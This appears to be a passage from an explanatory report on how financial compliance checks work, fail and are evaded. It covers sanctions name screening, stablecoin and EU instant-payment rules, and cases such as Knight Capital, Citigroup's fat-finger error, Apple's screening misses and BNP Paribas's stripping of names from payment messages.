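With a threshold of 85%, the software misses the payment to "D. Tarkhovin". A threshold of 73% would catch it but would also stop the shopkeeper's payment. The bank could add a special rule for initials, but that would produce alerts for every Daniel and Daria Tarkhovin. Commercial systems combine several methods to reduce these errors. OFAC's free search tool also uses one method to compare letters and another to compare how names sound. OFAC does not recommend a threshold for its tool, so each firm has to choose and defend its own, much as a broker has to defend a credit limit.

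A member of staff reviews the alert by comparing the rest of the list entry with what the bank knows about the recipient, starting with the full name and then details such as a date of birth or an address. If the listed man was born in 1961 and the recipient is 26, the reviewer releases the payment. If the details match, the bank blocks the money and reports it. Payment messages often lack a date of birth, so the reviewer may have to ask the customer or the other bank for it and hold the payment until they answer. A reviewer who is still unsure can contact OFAC.

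Screening software therefore selects which payments to hold, and a person usually decides what happens to them. In pre-trade controls, a broker's software rejects an order by itself in a fraction of a second. Checking an order against a broker's limits is also simpler, because the order's size and price are numbers in the message, while screening software has to infer a person's identity from a name.

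### Ten true matches in a million payments

Even a fairly accurate filter produces mostly false alerts, because almost all payments are lawful. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a bank handles 1,000,000 payments and 10 of them involve a listed party. A filter that detects 95% of true matches and wrongly flags 1% of the other payments would produce about 10,000 false alerts and 9 or 10 correct ones.

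On average, the filter catches 9.5 of the 10 true matches. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 lawful payments, which is about 10,000. Only one alert in roughly 1,050 is therefore true. In general, if *p* is the share of payments that are true matches, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alert rate, then

share of alerts that are true = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here *p* is 0.00001, so *f* affects the result far more than *d*. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would add half a true alert. To make half of all alerts true, the bank would have to cut the false-alert rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 105,000.

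Software that is good at comparing names can still have a false-alert rate of 1%, because it compares each payment with the whole list. If the list contains 20,000 names and aliases, and a lawful payment has a one in two million chance of resembling any particular one, the chance that it resembles at least one is about 1%. Every addition to the list increases that chance a little.

Human review removes most of the false alerts, but true matches are so rare that even accurate reviewers can stop more lawful payments than unlawful ones. Suppose reviewers correctly release 99.9% of the lawful payments in the queue and correctly stop 95% of the true matches. They would then stop about 10 lawful payments and 9 unlawful ones. They would also have examined more than 10,000 alerts, which would take over 800 hours at five minutes each. Assuming constant accuracy throughout the queue is optimistic,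 because a reviewer who has released a thousand payments in a row may well expect the next one to be lawful.

Whether catching 9.5 forbidden payments justifies delaying 10,000 others depends on how much harm the forbidden ones would do, and stopping a payment for missile parts justifies a great deal of inconvenience. But the ratio of delayed payments to caught ones depends heavily on how rare the forbidden act is. When only one payment in 100,000 is unlawful, improving the software helps much less than one might expect.

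### Companies that are not on the list

Some forbidden parties do not appear on OFAC's list. Under the 50 percent rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons together own half or more of it, directly or indirectly. US firms must treat such a company as if OFAC had listed it.

Suppose Tarkhovin owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of Alder Shipping. The holding company is blocked because Tarkhovin owns half of it, and Alder is blocked because a blocked company owns half of it. OFAC does not multiply the two shares, which would give Tarkhovin only a quarter of Alder. If Tarkhovin owned 49% of the holding company, and no other blocked person had a stake in either business, neither would be blocked. The rule concerns ownership, so a company that Tarkhovin merely controls, perhaps through a loyal director, is not blocked automatically.

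Name matching cannot detect any of this. No name on the list resembles "Alder Shipping", so a payment to the company gets a low score and goes through. The company's ownership is recorded in a share register, possibly in a country that keeps its registers private. Banks can buy data about corporate ownership or ask their customers, but both sources may be out of date, for example if Tarkhovin bought the deciding 1% the previous week.

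Under anti-money-laundering rules, banks already generally collect the names of people who own 25% or more of a company customer. If three investors on the sanctions list each owned 20% of a company, the company would be blocked because they would own 60% together, but none of them would reach 25%. FinCEN and OFAC note that in February 2026 FinCEN also stopped requiring banks to identify a customer's owners again each time the customer opens another account. Banks collect this information only about their own customers, so they may know very little about the company at the other end of a payment.

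Strict liability still applies, so a bank that pays Alder Shipping may have broken the law even though Alder is on no official list. The bank's best defence is that it looked into ownership where the risk seemed high. Software can help check ownership by comparing names against purchased data on companies that sanctioned parties own. The check then relies on the data supplier's research as well as on OFAC's list.

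### Stablecoins and the first federal mandate

A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep a steady value, nearly always one US dollar. The issuer sells tokens for dollars and buys them back at the same price. Holders can transfer them to one another on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no bank operates. The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, created a federal licensing system for issuers of payment stablecoins. It also requires these issuers to maintain an effective sanctions compliance programme, "including verification of sanctions lists".

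That was the first time federal law had explicitly required any US person to have such a programme, according to Subject to Inquiry's *OFAC Details Sanctions Compliance Expectations for the Stablecoin Industry* (2026). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FinCEN, OFAC Proposed Rule on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) explains that other firms face penalties for forbidden dealings but not for lacking a programme. Stablecoin issuers will face penalties for both. The Act allows fines of up to $100,000 a day for a material failure to maintain the programme, and another $100,000 a day if the failure is knowing, according to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers to Implement* (2026). The proposed definition of "knowingly" includes cases where the issuer should have known.

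FinCEN and OFAC proposed the detailed rules in April 2026. OFAC's part would turn the five components of its 2019 framework from advice into minimum requirements. Each issuer could decide how often to assess its risks and which tools to use, but would have to provide training at least once a year. FinCEN's part repeats the Act's requirement that issuers have the technical capability to "block, freeze, and reject" transactions that break federal or state law.

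An issuer can have that capability because stablecoins move through a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that records how many tokens belong to each address. An address works somewhat like an account number. Many issuers can set their contract to block transfers to or from a particular address, which freezes the tokens there. Some can also destroy, or "burn", frozen tokens and issue replacements, for instance when a court orders the return of stolen money.

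Once an address is on the contract's own list, the contract checks every attempted transfer against that list before any tokens move. The match is exact, so there is no similarity score or reviewer. Holders cannot avoid the check by switching banks, because every transfer of that token uses the same contract. In these respects, the check is more complete than a bank's filter.

The proposal separates having this capability from having a duty to use it. FinCEN's provision does not require an issuer to work out which transfers are illegal. The duty to use the capability comes from other laws, court orders and, above all, sanctions. OFAC considers an issuer to control its tokens through the smart contract even when third parties trade them. If a blocked person uses the contract, the issuer has provided a prohibited service, for which it is strictly liable, and must block the tokens.

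An issuer often cannot tell who is using the contract, because a transfer between two strangers shows their addresses but not their names. OFAC publishes some addresses that belong to listed people, and the proposal treats screening for those as a minimum. CLS Blue Sky Blog says it is unclear how an issuer could recognise a blocked person at any other address unless it already knew whose address it was. Blockchain analysis companies sell estimates of who controls an address, but these are weaker evidence than a customer's passport.

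The same problem led officials to a different conclusion on money laundering. FinCEN provisionally decided against making issuers report suspicious transfers between people they don't deal with directly. Issuers would have had to monitor transfers around the world, and FinCEN expected many of the reports to be of little use. It also feared that issuers would file "defensive" reports to avoid criticism from examiners. In June, FinCEN and the banking agencies likewise proposed that issuers identify only the customers they deal with directly, and provisionally rejected a "global" duty as unfeasible (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*).

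FinCEN and OFAC have a reasonable answer to the charge of inconsistency. Issuers deal directly with a small number of customers, mostly large institutions, and the two agencies believe that most crime involving stablecoins happens in later transfers. A blocking duty covering only the issuer's own customers would therefore miss most of the problem. From 2015 to November 2025, OFAC received about 5,800 reports of blocked property and 3,000 of rejected transactions that mentioned a specific stablecoin, so firms were already acting on sanctions in this market. This explains why issuers need the power to freeze tokens anywhere, but it is a much weaker reason to hold them strictly liable for failing to recognise a sanctioned person who is not their customer. OFAC could soften the effect of strict liability by treating good blockchain analysis as a mitigating factor, as its guidelines already allow.

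The detailed sanctions rules are behind the statute. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its main rule for stablecoin issuers on 21 October 2026. It left sanctions and money laundering to a separate rulemaking with the Treasury, which was still to come, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). The Act and the OCC's rule both take effect on 18 January 2027. As of June, FinCEN and OFAC's proposal had no timetable for completion, Subject to Inquiry reported, and its requirements would apply only twelve months after the final version. Even if the agencies had finished in June, the Act would have required issuers to run an effective programme for about five months before the regulation defining one applied.

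### Why Europe stopped screening each instant payment

The European Union has moved in the opposite direction for one kind of payment. An instant payment in euros must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, at any hour. Nobody can review an alert in that time, so a bank that screened instant payments individually had to reject whatever its filter flagged. With the invented figures above, about 10,000 of every million payments would fail, nearly all of them lawful.

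The EU's Instant Payments Regulation, adopted in 2024, replaced that check with regular checks of each bank's own customers. Since January 2025, a bank that offers instant payments must check whether any of its customers are subject to the EU's targeted financial sanctions, which freeze the assets of named people and organisations. It must check at least once every calendar day, and immediately after any new or amended sanctions take effect. While an instant payment is under way, the banks at either end may not check the payer and the recipient against those sanctions. The regulation forbids this extra check because one cautious bank could otherwise make payments from every other bank unreliable.

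The method works because the payer and the recipient each have an account with a regulated provider, and each provider checks its own customers. If both providers do this properly, neither party to the payment is on the list. A bank also knows much more about its own customer than about a stranger named in a payment message. It has usually seen the customer's proof of identity, so it can often check a date of birth as well as a name against the list.

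Checking customers also reduces repeated alerts. Suppose Dora Tarkovin makes 300 payments a year and her name resembles one on the sanctions list. A filter on payments might produce 300 alerts, while a check on customers produces one. Once a reviewer has compared her date of birth with the list, the bank can reuse the result until her details or the list entry changes. The reviewer has hours to decide, and no payment has to fail in the meantime.

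The arrangement requires each bank to rely on the other's work. If the recipient's bank has overlooked a listed customer, the payer's bank will not catch the mistake, whereas two separate filters might have. The regulation tries to compensate by requiring that member states be able to fine a company at least 10% of its annual turnover for failing to make the daily check. There may also be a short gap between when a new measure takes effect and when a bank finishes checking its customers against it.

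This reliance is easier to accept under EU law than under US law. The EU's main regulation freezing assets over the war in Ukraine, for example, protects people who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking it. A European bank that pays a listed person because another bank failed in its duty therefore has a defence. Under OFAC's strict liability, a US bank in the same position could only ask for a smaller penalty.

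The EU's prohibition on extra checks covers only its own targeted sanctions, so it does not stop banks from screening instant payments for other reasons, such as money-laundering rules or other countries' sanctions. A European bank with business in the United States may still check each payment against OFAC's list and reject any it cannot clear within ten seconds.

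## How checks fail when nobody is trying to evade them

Checks on orders and payments often fail even when nobody is trying to evade them. The published cases show four kinds of fault: the firm has no check at the point where the error arises, the check's threshold is so loose that only an extreme mistake exceeds it, the check produces a warning that people can ignore or dismiss, or the check runs on incomplete data.

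Each fault needs a different fix. Lowering a limit does nothing if the firm has not connected it to the software that sends orders, and better data does not help if a trader clicks past the warning. The largest failures combine several faults, because one working check in the right place would usually have prevented them.

### Knight Capital's router

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012 cost the firm more than $460 million.

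The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. The router had used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now send orders indefinitely if activated.

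In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. It was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's old flag, the yes-or-no setting on each order that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required anyone to.

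On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag activated Power Peg. The router turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling more than 397 million shares. That is nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order, at a rate of about 1,500 trades a second. The faulty algorithm in the SEC's hypothetical example two years earlier had sent 1,000 orders a second.

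Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

### The controls Knight did not have

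The market access rule had been in force for about a year. Knight had checks for erroneous orders, but most of them ran before orders reached the router. The 212 customer orders were ordinary, so they passed those checks. The error arose afterwards, and the SEC found that Knight had no adequate control at the last step before orders reached the market. Knight could, for example, have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Another part of its system had already recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not send that information to the router.

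The router had one relevant check, which capped an order's price at 9.5% from the best price in the market. It would not have stopped a mistaken order at a normal price. It also did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 orders were of this kind.

Knight also had no firm-wide capital threshold that could automatically stop orders. The unwanted shares went into a holding account with a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. The final positions totaled about $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the limit. If they grew steadily, they would have passed the limit in about a second.

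Knight relied instead on people watching a screen that showed positions after trades had happened. The screen gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the people watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building when the market opened but could not quickly find its source.

Knight's staff had already missed one warning. From 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of them. The emails included the router's name and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

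The firm also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Disconnecting the router before looking for the cause would have delayed some customers' orders but avoided much of the loss.

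Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), this was the first enforcement case under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss. The risk of such a loss gave Knight a much stronger reason to install good controls than the risk of a fine did, but Knight still had not installed them.

### How $444 billion became $1.4 billion

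Citigroup's London broker had many more checks in place when its trader typed 58 million into the wrong field in May 2022. Figures from the FCA show what happened to the order:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
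| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares, which was about 0.3% of the mistaken order but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

The hard blocks removed 56% of the order by value. The execution system then rejected seven orders because data was missing or the local market was closed for a holiday, not because they were too large. The trader also happened to have chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the rest of the day. A faster one could have sold much more in the same fourteen minutes.

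Missing data also helped to hide the mistake. The trader checked the order's value in a field that normally showed the number of index units multiplied by the index price, about $7,684. A data feed had failed that morning, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

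Next, a pop-up box listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most concerned individual orders that were unusually large in dollars or compared with the stock's normal trading volume. A separate warning, meant to appear when the whole order exceeded $100 million, did appear but stated only that the total could not be found "due to lack of market data". The trader chose "Override soft warnings" without reading the full list. A final box then gave the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

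So a correctly displayed figure did not stop the trader either, even though it was more than 3,000 times too large. Habit may explain part of this. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK regulator responsible for the soundness of large financial firms, describes an earlier error on the same desk in November 2020. That trader had also closed a pop-up warning, and said traders often saw it because of problems with market data and price limits.

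The failed data feed had opposite effects at different stages. The warning about the whole order let the trader continue when the software could not calculate the total, while the execution system rejected some orders because it lacked data about them. Rejecting orders whenever data is missing will stop some lawful trades, but a check that passes whatever it cannot evaluate gives the least protection when a firm's systems are already failing.

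Some of the firm's limits were also too loose. One hard block stopped any order for more than $2 billion of a single company's shares, so an order for $1.9 billion, 33 times the value of the whole intended trade, could pass. Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million three days later. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. The control suspended only eight of the mistaken orders, and the FCA found that the 5% setting would have suspended more.

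The most important missing control was a hard block on an order's total value, which the firm's New York desk had set at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that it would have cancelled the entire order. This assumes the block could have calculated the total, although the equivalent warning could not. That seems likely, because other fields on the screen did calculate it. A hard block based on each stock's daily trading volume would also have cancelled the whole order. The London desk had one, but applied it only to orders that bypassed the firm's trading algorithms.

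The people monitoring the trading did not stop the order either. The execution system generated 284 alerts about large orders. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate them, but instead phoned trading desks and read newswires to find out why the market had fallen. A second monitoring team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and that team sent an email about the problem twenty minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the order.

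A year earlier, the same firm had failed to notice that a check was switched off. In January 2021, its technicians switched off a control in its order router because another system already performed the same test. A software bug switched off three other controls at the same time, including the one that detected duplicate orders. That May, the router began sending orders in a single stock at about 600 a second. An exchange was the first to notice, and the router had generated 1,066,493 orders by the time staff stopped it. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the firm's own monitors saw nothing unusual because the disabled control could not alert them.

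### Listed names that screening missed

A large trading error soon shows up as a loss, but a forbidden payment that passes a sanctions filter looks like any other payment, so a fault in the filter can last for years.

On 24 February 2015 OFAC listed SIS, a Slovenian software company, and its majority owner, Savo Stjepanovic, under its sanctions on drug traffickers. SIS sold apps through Apple's App Store. Apple screened its app developers against the new entries on the same day and found no match, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019). The company appeared as "SIS DOO" in Apple's records and as "SIS d.o.o." on the sanctions list ("d.o.o." is the Slovenian abbreviation for a limited company).

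Converting both names to lower case and removing the punctuation would have made them identical. Without that step, their score on the simple similarity measure described earlier is only 40%, because turning one into the other takes six changes and the longer name has ten characters.

Apple had other information that could have revealed the match. Its records contained the same address that OFAC had published. They also contained Stjepanovic's full name, but as the account's "administrator", and Apple screened only people recorded as "developers". Apple identified SIS two years later, after improving its software. By then SIS had transferred some apps to another company, and Apple kept paying that company for several more months.

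Apple reported the violations itself and settled for $466,912. OFAC did not consider the case egregious, but said the number and duration of the violations and the "multiple points of failure" showed reckless disregard for sanctions. The Report on Supply Chain Compliance (2020) compares Apple's case with a 2018 penalty against Cobham Holdings, which had also screened a listed party, found no match and gone ahead with the sale.

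A British case shows how a bank can have the right spelling in one system and not in another. On 6 February 2023 a person on the UK sanctions list used a British passport to open an account with Halifax, part of Bank of Scotland. The passport spelled the first name and surname slightly differently from the list, in ways common when Russian names are translated into English, and left out the middle name. The bank's sanctions filter produced no alert, according to *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) from the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the part of the UK Treasury that enforces financial sanctions.

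Leaving out a middle name can lower a match score more than a spelling mistake. If the sanctions list had "Dorel Marin Tarkhovin" and a passport had "Dorel Tarkhovin", the simple score would be only 71%. Commercial software may handle missing names better, but in the Halifax case the bank's filter could not match the changed letters either.

The next day, a different filter at the bank recognised the customer. It looked for politically exposed persons, such as senior officials and their relatives, who may present a higher risk of corruption. The bank had bought a commercial list for this filter that included the passport spelling, but it had not bought one for sanctions screening. On 20 February a member of staff reviewed the alert and found that the customer had been under sanctions, but thought that both the EU and the UK had removed the customer from their lists, when only the EU had.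 The bank had not explicitly told staff to refer such cases to its sanctions specialists.

The account stayed open until 24 February, when a separate investigation identified the customer. Of the £76,000 paid into it, £75,000 arrived after the review had begun. Most of the money therefore got through because of a mistake in handling a correct alert, not because of the missed spelling. A temporary freeze during the review would have stopped the £75,000.

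Bank of Scotland reported the payments, and OFSI halved the bank's penalty to £160,000. OFSI does not require firms to buy commercial lists, but it expects firms with greater exposure to sanctions to improve their lists in some way. Adding known spellings to the list is probably better than lowering the match threshold, which would produce more false alerts for every name on the list.

The third case concerns ownership. In June and July 2022, Apple's Irish subsidiary paid £635,618.75 to Okko, a Russian app developer owned by a company on the UK sanctions list. OFSI's *ADI Public Penalty Notice* (2026) imposed a £390,000 penalty on the subsidiary. The subsidiary had hired an outside company to do the screening, and the checks failed. The law firm Duane Morris explains that OFSI still held the subsidiary responsible because it had made the payments. Since June 2022, UK civil penalties for sanctions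 violations have not required knowledge or suspicion, so the supplier's mistake was not a defence.

### The faults that examiners keep finding

FINRA's annual reports suggest that Knight and Citigroup were extreme examples of common faults. Every finding about the market access rule in the 2024 report appears again, sometimes slightly reworded, in the 2025 and 2026 reports.

Several findings concern missing checks. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* for 2024 describes brokers that had no order limits, capital thresholds or duplicate-order controls for some trading systems. It also lists the incomplete price checks mentioned earlier, which resemble Knight's failure to cover orders for the opening auction. The 2026 list gives more examples of orders excluded from checks.

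Loose thresholds are another recurring problem. In some cases, brokers raised a threshold temporarily and failed to lower it again. Citigroup's 15% setting was a similar problem, although the firm had not given it an end date.

Other brokers had set their limits without enough data. Some did not consider how many shares were normally available to trade, or how long the supply took to recover after a large order. In 2025 FINRA added a finding that some brokers do not combine a customer's activity across separate systems. The customer's total activity could be excessive even if each system worked correctly.

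Dismissible warnings are not among the findings, although FINRA deals with them in its recommendations on soft blocks.

The repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, because FINRA carries text over from year to year and does not publish how many brokers had each fault. But Hedge Fund Law Report's *A Look at FINRA's 2025 Oversight Report* quotes FINRA as describing the repeated findings as ones "we continue to note in recent oversight activities". The faults therefore still occur more than a decade after the rule took effect, though they may have become more or less common.

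### Whether annual reviews catch the faults

Knight had both an annual review and a chief executive's certificate, and neither revealed the problem with its router.

Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm complied. This review could not identify missing controls because it covered only existing ones, and staff did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Later reviews followed written procedures, but staff disagreed about whether some of those procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed.

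Knight's written description of its controls was also incomplete. Until July 2012 it left out a market-making desk that had caused a loss of nearly $7.5 million in October 2011. On a Monday morning, that desk had still been using data from a weekend test to produce real price quotes. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that the controls complied, as it should have. The SEC treated this as a violation, although it accepted that the wording was an unintentional drafting error. Better wording would not have helped, because the chief executive and the eight senior employees who had signed supporting certificates all believed that the controls complied.

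Citigroup's reviewers, by contrast, found serious weaknesses well before the 2022 error. In August 2020 internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders in Europe had good reasons for overriding warnings, including in the system where the error later occurred. They warned that mistaken orders could disrupt the market. That same month the Prudential Regulation Authority wrote to firms about the importance of automated blocks on large trades. Citigroup assessed itself against the letter and in March 2021 identified 59 improvements. The regulator acknowledged that the firm fixed a significant majority of the problems raised by internal reviews, but more than a year after that assessment the London desk still had no hard block on an order's total value.

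The firm also reviewed its trading limits every year, but in the 2021 review it did not notice that it had recorded one limit incorrectly. Its inventory of controls omitted the price and volume checks in the order-entry system. In another system, traders had changed a limit about 985 times in fourteen months without the required approval, which they did not know they needed.

These cases show that a firm can complete its annual review and sign its certificate while it has a fault large enough to threaten its survival or disrupt a market. They do not show how often annual reviews work, because regulators publish penalties when controls fail, but a review that finds a missing limit and leads to a repair rarely becomes public.

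Testing controls with deliberately bad orders could reveal more than going through a checklist. FINRA recommends that brokers check whether their controls would stop mistaken orders in different scenarios, such as a large order in a thinly traded stock, and whether hard blocks trigger. An outside expert found that Citigroup had tested each of its systems separately but had not followed a trade through all of them. A bank can test its sanctions filter by running misspelled versions of listed names through it. OFSI, the British sanctions regulator, says in *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) that it looks at how well controls work, not only at whether a firm has them.

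A test of this kind would probably have exposed Citigroup's missing limit, since typing a number into the wrong field is an easy mistake to imagine. It would have found Knight's fault only if someone had run it on the eighth server. The SEC suggested a simpler precaution for Knight, having a second person check that the new code was on every server.

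## How checks are evaded

The checks at Knight, Citigroup and Apple failed by accident, but people who want a forbidden order or payment to go through can exploit the same weaknesses and create new ones.

A check needs accurate facts about the action, the true identity of whoever is behind it, a position on the action's route, and an operator who wants the check to work. Evaders have undermined each of these. Banks deleted customers' names from payment messages, sanctioned parties traded through front companies, and money moved through institutions with weak checks or through software with none. In one US case, according to regulators, a broker loosened its controls to please its most profitable customer. Public knowledge of these methods comes mainly from enforcement records, which cover only evaders the authorities caught, so they cannot show how much evasion succeeds.

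### Payments with the names removed

BNP Paribas, the largest bank in France, pleaded guilty in 2014 to conspiring to violate US sanctions. In the statement of facts attached to its plea, the bank admitted moving at least $8.8 billion through the US financial system for sanctioned parties in Sudan, Cuba and Iran (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. BNP Paribas S.A*, 2014).

Dollar payments between foreign banks usually pass through a bank in the United States, whose filter searches each payment message for listed names and embargoed countries. BNP Paribas agreed with its Sudanese customers to leave their names out of these messages. Until 2004 its written policy barred staff from naming Sudanese entities in messages to American banks, and staff stamped some payment orders "ATTENTION: US EMBARGO". According to its settlement with OFAC, the bank sometimes replaced the customer's name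 with its own. It also passed payments through other foreign banks, so the message reaching the United States named only the intermediary.

The US filters worked when the payment message contained the relevant information. In February 2006 BNP Paribas staff accidentally left references to Cuban parties in three payments, and US banks blocked all three. BNP Paribas then removed the references and sent the money again through one of the banks that had blocked it. The payment went through because the message no longer contained anything for the filter to match.

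BNP Paribas's compliance staff knew who the customers were without needing a filter. In September 2005, compliance officers in Geneva took their concerns to senior executives, one of whom dismissed the concerns and asked that nobody take minutes. At a meeting the following July, senior compliance staff approved more Sudanese business. The reason given in an email about the meeting was that "the commercial stakes are significant".

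The $8.8 billion consists of payments that the bank processed after it had clear warning that they were illegal:

| Country | Payments counted | Total | When they stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | July 2006 to June 2007 | $6.4 billion | About a month after OFAC raised the matter |
| Cuba | October 2004 to early 2010 | $1.75 billion | Soon after prosecutors contacted the bank |
| Iran | 2009, and December 2011 to November 2012 | $0.69 billion | Nearly three years after prosecutors contacted the bank |

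The Sudanese business ended because of an inquiry, not an alert from a filter. OFAC officials met executives of the New York branch in May 2007 and asked the bank to investigate itself. Prosecutors followed in December 2009 but received no meaningful records from Geneva until May 2013, and much of the text was blacked out because of Swiss secrecy law. The delay made it harder to charge the individuals responsible.

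### Whether penalties and better messages stopped it

BNP Paribas agreed to forfeit $8.83 billion and pay a $140 million fine. The U.S. Department of Justice described the total as the largest financial penalty ever imposed in a criminal case. Firstpost (2014) reported that regulators also barred the bank from certain dollar transactions for a year.

Two Dutch banks had paid much less for similar conduct. ABN AMRO paid $80 million in 2005, and ING forfeited $619 million in 2012.

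The ABN AMRO penalty worried people at BNP Paribas. In January 2006 a compliance officer in Paris reviewed the case and told senior colleagues that their bank also omitted customers' details. Another message that month warned that a risk the bank had thought non-existent was "becoming a little less so", but the payments continued for years.

A rough calculation suggests that the early penalties were too small to deter a bank that thought it would probably escape notice. The plea agreement set the $140 million fine at twice what BNP Paribas had gained from the offence, so the gain was $70 million. If the bank had expected a penalty the size of ABN AMRO's $80 million, the business would have been profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught was above 87.5% ($70 million ÷ $80 million). With the eventual penalty of $8.97 billion, that threshold falls to about 0.8%, but nobody in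 2006 could have known the penalty would be so large. The calculation also leaves out damage to the bank's reputation and the risk of prison for its staff.

Payment networks and governments also changed the payment messages. Many of the concealed transactions were "cover payments", in which one message with the full details goes directly between the customers' banks and a second message moves the dollars. The second message used to have no place for the customers' names. In November 2009 Swift, the network that carries most international payment messages, introduced a version with fields for both the original payer and the final recipient. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, expects payments to include information about both.

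A blank name field is now a warning sign, and software can detect one far more reliably than it can match a misspelled name. But the rules cannot ensure that the name entered is the right one, so an evader can enter someone else's name instead of leaving the field blank.

The plea agreement also required BNP Paribas, during five years of probation, to tell prosecutors about any customer or bank that asked it to withhold or alter a name in an apparent attempt to avoid sanctions. The requirement covered failed attempts as well as successful ones, but it depended on the honesty of a bank that had been hiding such requests.

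### Front companies, proxies and shared accounts

A sanctioned party can use a front company to send a payment message with every field complete. The message names a real, registered company that is not on the sanctions list.

BNP Paribas had a customer that was registered in Dubai but wholly owned by an Iranian energy group, as the bank's own customer records showed. In December 2011, a British bank blocked one of the company's payments and told BNP Paribas that it would no longer deal with the company because of its ties to Iran. The next month, the US branch of a German bank rejected another payment after its own research found that the company was "controlled from Iran". BNP Paribas kept the customer until November 2012 and processed $586 million for it after the first warning.

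The British and German banks caught what BNP Paribas was willing to overlook. This supports having several banks check the same payment, a practice the EU largely gave up for instant payments. But the additional checks worked only because those banks looked into the company's ownership. If all the banks had run the same name filter against the same list, they would all have missed the company.

Iran's use of front companies extends far beyond one bank's customer. On 24 August 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced Operation Economic Outcast, a campaign to cut Iran off from international finance. On 23 November OFAC sanctioned more than two dozen Iranian exchange houses, front companies and people. Iranian exchange houses and companies affiliated with Iranian banks operate through thousands of front companies, most prominently in Dubai and Hong Kong, according to the Treasury statement reported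 in Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Two Dozen Iranian Exchange Houses and Front Companies* (2026).

The new entries in OFAC's *Iran-related Designations* (2026) include Dubai companies whose names suggest that they sell building materials or spare parts for heavy machinery. The spare-parts company dates from July 2017, so it existed for about nine years before a name filter could catch it. The building-materials company dates from December 2023 and had about three years. Both may have done honest business for part of that time. If the Treasury's estimate is right, the November action reached at most a percent or two of the front companies, and registering a replacement is probably easier than investigating one.

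A sanctioned owner can also transfer shares to relatives or associates, so that the recorded stake falls below the threshold in OFAC's 50 percent rule. Or a relative can deal with an investment firm on the owner's behalf. In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA Capital, a venture capital firm in San Francisco, about $216 million for managing an investment for Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire on its sanctions list. Kerimov's nephew was the go-between, and OFAC found that the firm knew it was managing Kerimov's money.

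US sanctions law applies to any property in which a listed person has an interest, so putting another name on the documents does not make the dealing lawful. OFAC can therefore punish a firm that knows about the interest, as GVA Capital did, but the rule is much less help to a bank that sees only the documents. Public registers of company owners could help, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the federal database that Congress had ordered.

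In securities markets, a shared account can hide who is trading. Under a "master-sub" arrangement, one customer opens an account with a broker and lets other traders use sub-accounts beneath it. The broker may apply its checks to that customer while knowing little about the people who choose the orders. A single trader can also spread orders among several brokers so that none of them sees the whole pattern.

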